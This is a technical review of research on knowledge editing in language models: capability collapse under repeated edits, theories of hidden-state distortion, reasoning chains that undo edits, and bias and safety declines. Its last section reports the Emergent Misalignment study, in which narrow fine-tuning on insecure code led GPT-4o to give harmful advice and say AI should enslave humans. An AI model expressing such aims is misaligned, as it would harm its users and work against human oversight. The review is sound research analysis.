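Gu, Xu and colleagues (2024) ran one of the first systematic tests in *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models*. They used four editors (ROME, MEMIT, MEND and KN) to write ZsRE facts into GPT-2 XL, LLaMA-1 7B and LLaMA-2 7B. KN looks for individual neurons linked to a fact and changes their weights. They then tested the edited models on eight tasks unrelated to the edits, including school mathematics, summarization, dialogue and judging whether a sentence is positive or negative.

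A single KN edit brought LLaMA-1's scores close to zero on every task. With ROME, scores fluctuated but tended to fall over the first 10 to 20 edits. With MEND and MEMIT, larger batches of edits lowered scores more in most cases.

Gu and colleagues blame overfitting, meaning that the editor fits the new facts so closely that the model gets worse at everything else. As evidence, they measured how far each weight moved relative to its original value:

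$$\delta = \left|\frac{\Delta W}{W}\right|$$

After one ROME edit to GPT-2 XL, 20% of the weights in the edited matrix had changed by more than 7.7%. After 15 edits, 73% had. The changes build up quickly, but this does not show that overfitting caused the loss of ability.

Their remedy, RECT, keeps the changes that are largest relative to the original weight (those with the highest $\delta$) and cancels the rest. If a weight of 2 changes by 0.02 and a weight of 6 changes by 0.6, the relative changes are 1% and 10%, so RECT would cancel the first before the second. Keeping the top 40% of changes preserved over 94% of the editors' reliability and generalization. Across 20 edits, RECT also protected performance on summarization and question answering, but it helped less with sentiment analysis.

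Gu and colleagues did not determine whether RECT would work for longer sequences of edits. It failed in later tests by Zhang and colleagues, where models edited with RECT scored near zero on general language tasks after 3,000 edits.

Lin, Beigi and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Dual Facets*, followed LLaMA-2 7B through 100 single edits. The table shows results from four of their eight tests, in percent.

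| Editor | Edits | Exam questions (MMLU) | Common sense | Programming | Multilingual questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 46.8 | 49.6 | 18.2 | 26.8 |
| ROME | 10 | 46.6 | 50.2 | 17.8 | 27.0 |
| ROME | 100 | 25.5 | 19.0 | 2.8 | 8.0 |
| MEMIT | 10 | 46.7 | 51.1 | 16.6 | 26.7 |
| MEMIT | 100 | 22.9 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GRACE | 100 | 46.8 | 49.6 | 18.2 | 26.8 |

After 100 edits with ROME or MEMIT, the model scored about 25% on MMLU, roughly what guessing would score on questions with four options. The programming test showed the collapse much more clearly because it has no options to guess from. GRACE did no measurable harm because it leaves the original weights unchanged. Larger models, instruction tuning, bigger batches and edits to deeper layers all reduced the damage from ROME and MEMIT, but none prevented it.

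*Should We Really Edit Language Models?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested up to 10,000 edits with ROME, MEMIT and PMET, a related editor. After 10,000 edits, the models answered every prompt with an empty string or random characters.

### Weak directions in the hidden states

A model's hidden states vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. Ren and colleagues argue that this makes editing dangerous, because even a small change can overwhelm the signal in a direction that normally varies little.

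To measure this, they ran models on $n = 100{,}000$ passages of web text, collected the hidden states at a given layer and subtracted the average. A singular value decomposition then gives a set of directions $u_k$, each with a singular value $\sigma_k$. The typical size of the signal along $u_k$ is $\sigma_k/\sqrt{n}$. If an edit shifts the hidden state by $\Delta h$, the shift along that direction is $c_k = u_k^T\Delta h$, and the relative change rate is

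$$R_k = \frac{|c_k|}{\sigma_k/\sqrt{n}} = \frac{\sqrt{n}\,|c_k|}{\sigma_k}$$

A value above 1 means that the edit moved the hidden state further along that direction than the normal signal does.

At layer 10 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the largest singular value was 302.6 and the smallest was 0.00000755. Dividing by $\sqrt{100{,}000} \approx 316$ gives typical signals of about 0.96 and 0.000000024. Suppose an edit shifts the hidden state by 0.001 along both directions:

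| Direction | Typical signal | Shift | $R_k$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest | 0.96 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Weakest | 0.000000024 | 0.001 | about 42,000 |

The shift is negligible in the strongest direction but tens of thousands of times the normal signal in the weakest. If later edits all push the same way, $R_k$ grows in proportion to the number of edits. Ren and colleagues suggest that these distortions spread through the later layers and disrupt reasoning.

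The argument assumes that hidden states have very weak directions, that a single edit is small enough for a linear approximation, and that the directions stay roughly fixed as edits accumulate. The measurements support the first assumption, although the paper's term, "dimensional collapse", is rather strong. In most of the Llama 3.1 layers measured, the effective rank, which estimates how many directions carry much of the signal, was between 75% and 80% of the maximum. It fell to 25% only in the last layer. The third assumption soon fails because the weaker directions drift during editing. Ren and colleagues acknowledge this drift and call their theory a falsifiable hypothesis.

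They also tested whether editors perform worse as $R_k$ rises. The table gives rank correlations between a typical $R_k$ and performance over a sequence of edits. Asterisks mark correlations significant at the 5% level.

| Editor | Reliability | Generalization | Locality | Portability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | −0.86* | −0.86* | −0.91* | −0.86* |
| MEMIT | −0.96* | −0.42 | −0.73* | −0.81* |
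| WISE | −0.77* | −0.08 | −0.49 | −0.66 |
| AlphaEdit | −0.20 | 0.64 | 0.03 | 0.35 |

ROME and MEMIT fit the theory, but AlphaEdit shows no significant correlation. With two of Ren and colleagues' twelve summaries of $R_k$, AlphaEdit's generalization even improved significantly as $R_k$ rose. They suggest that AlphaEdit's projection may explain the difference, but this is doubtful because *FisherEdit* found that switching off the projection hardly changed AlphaEdit's results on a similar model.

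Even the strong correlations are limited evidence. The reported significance levels imply only nine measurements per editor. Also, distortion and damage both tend to increase with the number of edits, so almost anything that grows during editing would correlate with the decline.

The measurements of $R_k$ give further reason to doubt that values above 1 indicate serious damage. After a single edit to Llama 3.1 with ROME, MEMIT or AlphaEdit, $R_k$ exceeded 1 in over 99.9% of directions at nearly every layer tested, yet all three editors still had a reliability of about 80%.

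The average shift at layer 30 was 9.00 for all three editors, although they compute different weight changes. At layer 31, it was between 0.03 and 0.53. The agreement at layer 30 suggests that much of the shift there came from the measurement procedure, not from the edits. In the last two layers tested on Llama 2 13B, where the shifts differed between these editors, only one of 5,120 directions had an $R_k$ above 1.

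### Weak or strong directions

Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, locate the danger in the strongest directions of the weight matrices, where random changes did the most harm.

One account concerns hidden states and the other concerns weights, but they still disagree about where an edit is safe, because a weight matrix's weaker output directions usually also carry weaker signals. The REVIVE filter, which confines edits to the matrix's weaker directions, greatly reduced the damage from editing. It should have increased the damage if large relative changes in weak directions were the main cause of collapse.

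Some results from Ren and colleagues also fit the rival account. They measured how closely the ten strongest directions of the hidden states at layer 30 aligned with the original ones, on a scale from 0 (at right angles) to 1 (fully aligned). The reliability figures come from their separate test of ROME on the same model.

| ROME edits to Llama 3.1 8B | Alignment of the ten strongest directions | Reliability (%) |
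|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.999 | 80 |
| 10 | 0.971 | 73 |
| 20 | 0.274 | 43 |
| 50 | 0.029 | 2 |

ROME failed at the same time as the strongest directions were lost. AlphaEdit did not collapse, and the alignment of these directions was still 0.962 at the end of the full sequence of edits. The matching timing doesn't prove that losing the directions caused the failure, because a collapsing model will have disordered hidden states whatever broke it. A more direct test would remove the part of each edit that affects weak hidden-state directions and check whether the lost abilities return.

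### Mathematics after editing a reasoning model

Ren and colleagues also edited DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model that writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers. They tested it on five sets of mathematics problems and three other benchmarks covering science and general knowledge. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Editor | Mathematics, 10 edits | Mathematics, 100 edits | Other benchmarks, 10 edits | Other benchmarks, 100 edits |
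|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 50.7 | 0.0 | 49.1 | 0.0 |
| RECT | 45.1 | 0.0 | 50.4 | 0.0 |
| MEND | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 53.9 | 53.1 | 53.1 | 52.9 |

The unedited model scored 53.5% in mathematics and 54.2% on the other benchmarks. RECT's 45.1% may be too low, because its scores on two different mathematics contests are identical, which looks like a copying error. The zeros mean that most of the edited models could no longer even guess at multiple-choice questions. AlphaEdit kept nearly all of the model's accuracy, so changing the weights 100 times need not destroy reasoning.

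At the end of the ZsRE sequence, the model edited with AlphaEdit gave the new answer 46% of the time, compared with 90% for the retrieval method SCR. The scores are all whole percentages, which suggests that the sequence had about 100 facts. AlphaEdit did far better on the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, even after 200 edits.

### How a chain of reasoning undoes an edit

An editing method such as AlphaEdit makes the new answer likely right after the question. A reasoning model may give that answer first, but as it continues writing, it generates related facts that the edit left unchanged, and these can lead it to a different conclusion.

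The examples that Ren and colleagues give show several ways this can happen:

| Question | Answer written into the model | What the model did | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who was the father of Eteocles? | Dagobert | Started with Dagobert, then placed Eteocles among the Frankish kings | Clovis I |
| Who was the spouse of Atreus? | Darius III | Accepted the answer, then recalled that Atreus was Greek and Darius Persian | No verified spouse |
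| Which constellation contains Tau Herculis? | Hornax | Invented a claim that Hornax is the Latin name for Hercules | Hercules |
| What is the name of Kanye West's child? | William Walker Scranton | Invented a film role for West and lost track of the question | The name of the invented character |

In the Tau Herculis example, the model used an invented justification to return to the correct old answer. In the Eteocles example, it rejected the new answer but did not return to the correct one, Oedipus, who is Eteocles' father in Greek myth. The edit had apparently made the model place Eteocles in the wrong period of history, and the model then chose a plausible father from that period. A user who read the reasoning would see what seemed to be a careful check, but the resulting answer was a new falsehood.

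These are selected cases, so they don't show how often each kind of failure occurs. But most of AlphaEdit's edits also failed in Gao and colleagues' tests when a larger model reasoned before answering.

All four edits contradicted something the model had already learned. A record of a real, private event might survive reasoning better, because the model has no earlier answer to return to. But the model would also have no other knowledge to support the record. A model reasoning about whether Ruth Calder sold a boat in Oban may find no other facts about her and conclude that the sale never happened, or it may invent details. The mathematics tests and the examples all involved short facts, so they don't show whether a record of an event would survive reasoning.

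### Using facts in the prompt

In another experiment, Ren and colleagues separated failures to store a fact from failures to reason with it. They combined edited versions of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with SCR, so the prompt contained relevant text regardless of what the weights had retained. The table gives portability in percent.

| Facts written | SCR with the original model | SCR after AlphaEdit | SCR after MEMIT | SCR after ROME |
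|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 47.9 | 43.6 | 41.4 | 25.4 |
| 100 | 42.9 | 38.4 | 37.9 | 0.0 |
| 500 | 47.6 | 42.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 1,000 | 46.3 | 29.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Full sequence | 46.4 | 26.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

After the full sequence of edits, the AlphaEdit model with SCR could repeat the new facts almost as well as the original model with SCR (81.9% compared with 84.4%), but it had become much worse at working out what followed from them. Retrieval therefore doesn't fully make up for damage to the weights.

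The damage could be limited to the edited subjects, since the portability questions are about them. Even so, a system that writes events into the weights and keeps a text copy as a backup might do worse with the text than an unedited model would.

### What benchmark scores leave out

Collapse within 100 edits is a failure of particular editors, not an unavoidable result of changing a model's weights. Better-regularized editors, which control more carefully how the weights change, can preserve performance for much longer. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, Llama 3 collapsed after 8,000 edits with AlphaEdit, but with editors that used the REVIVE filter it kept an average of 86% of its original performance on GLUE, a set of language tasks, after 10,000. Models edited with the batch-equivalent editors of Liu and colleagues also kept most of their MMLU scores through 10,000 single edits. These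 findings, along with AlphaEdit's mathematics results, count against Ren and colleagues' general conclusion that editing consistently damages a model's core abilities.

However, an edited model may keep its benchmark scores while losing other abilities. The GLUE tasks in these tests require short judgements, such as whether two sentences mean the same thing or whether one follows from the other. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions with four options. Neither benchmark tests whether the model can write a long argument or a working program, or stay consistent over many turns of conversation.

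The same experiments show damage that GLUE did not reveal. On CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts, the unedited Llama 3 scored 89.7%. After 10,000 edits with REVIVE, it scored 62.2% using MEMIT and 60.2% using AlphaEdit, not far above the roughly 50% expected by chance. A model can therefore retain most of its ability to classify sentences while losing much of its accuracy on facts about subjects similar to the edited ones.

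These benchmarks don't test event recall either, so a model with a good MMLU score could still have lost the ability to compare dates or list every matching event.

### Bias and safety after editing

*Flex Tape Can't Fix That* (2024) found that editing can also amplify a model's existing biases. Edited models became less confident, particularly about facts concerning Asian and African people. Editing a person's birthplace, citizenship or gender also disturbed unrelated facts about that person, such as their field of work.

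Some of this may be the usual damage to other facts about an edited subject, which Takahashi and colleagues found with ROME. This damage becomes a bias when it affects some groups more than others. Average locality scores can hide a large loss for one group if the loss for most people is small.

Li and colleagues tested the safety of edited Llama 2 models with two benchmarks. TruthfulQA checks whether a model chooses true answers over common misconceptions, and ToxiGen checks whether it can tell hateful statements from harmless ones. With most editing methods, scores fell after only dozens of edits, including for models already trained to behave safely.

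With many editing methods, some safety scores rose again at around 100 edits. Li and colleagues suspect that the model's knowledge had broken down by then, not that it had become safer. ToxiGen has only two answers, so random guessing scores about 50%. A working model that scores below 50% can appear to improve if editing leaves it guessing at random. Safety scores after editing mean little unless a separate test shows that the model still works.

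Neither benchmark measures refusal, since a model's ability to recognize hateful statements may not predict whether it will refuse to write them. Measuring refusal would require giving the model the same harmful requests before and after editing. It would also require harmless requests, to distinguish a model that refuses harmful requests from one that returns an empty string every time.

### Broad misbehaviour after narrow training

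The most striking changes in behaviour come from fine-tuning, not from knowledge editing. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user. The trained model then gave harmful advice and said AI should enslave humans in response to questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning they expressed harmful aims or values, while the original model gave no such answers.

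The broad misbehaviour did not appear when the user in the training data asked for the same insecure code for a computer security class. This suggests that, without that context, the model had learned something about the kind of assistant that would secretly harm its users, as well as how to write bad code.

This result doesn't apply directly to editors such as ROME. These editors write a particular answer about a particular subject, whereas fine-tuning on thousands of examples can reinforce a general way of behaving. The result is more relevant to methods that train events into the weights, because they also use large numbers of example answers.

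Training on events would normally teach a model to report what happened rather than take part in it. If Ruth Calder had lied about the condition of her boat, the training data would show an assistant truthfully describing her lie. The security-class result gives some reason to expect less harm from such records than from examples of an assistant deceiving its user. But those experiments used code, and the bias and safety tests used short facts, so the effect of a large collection of event records on a model's conduct is untested in this work.
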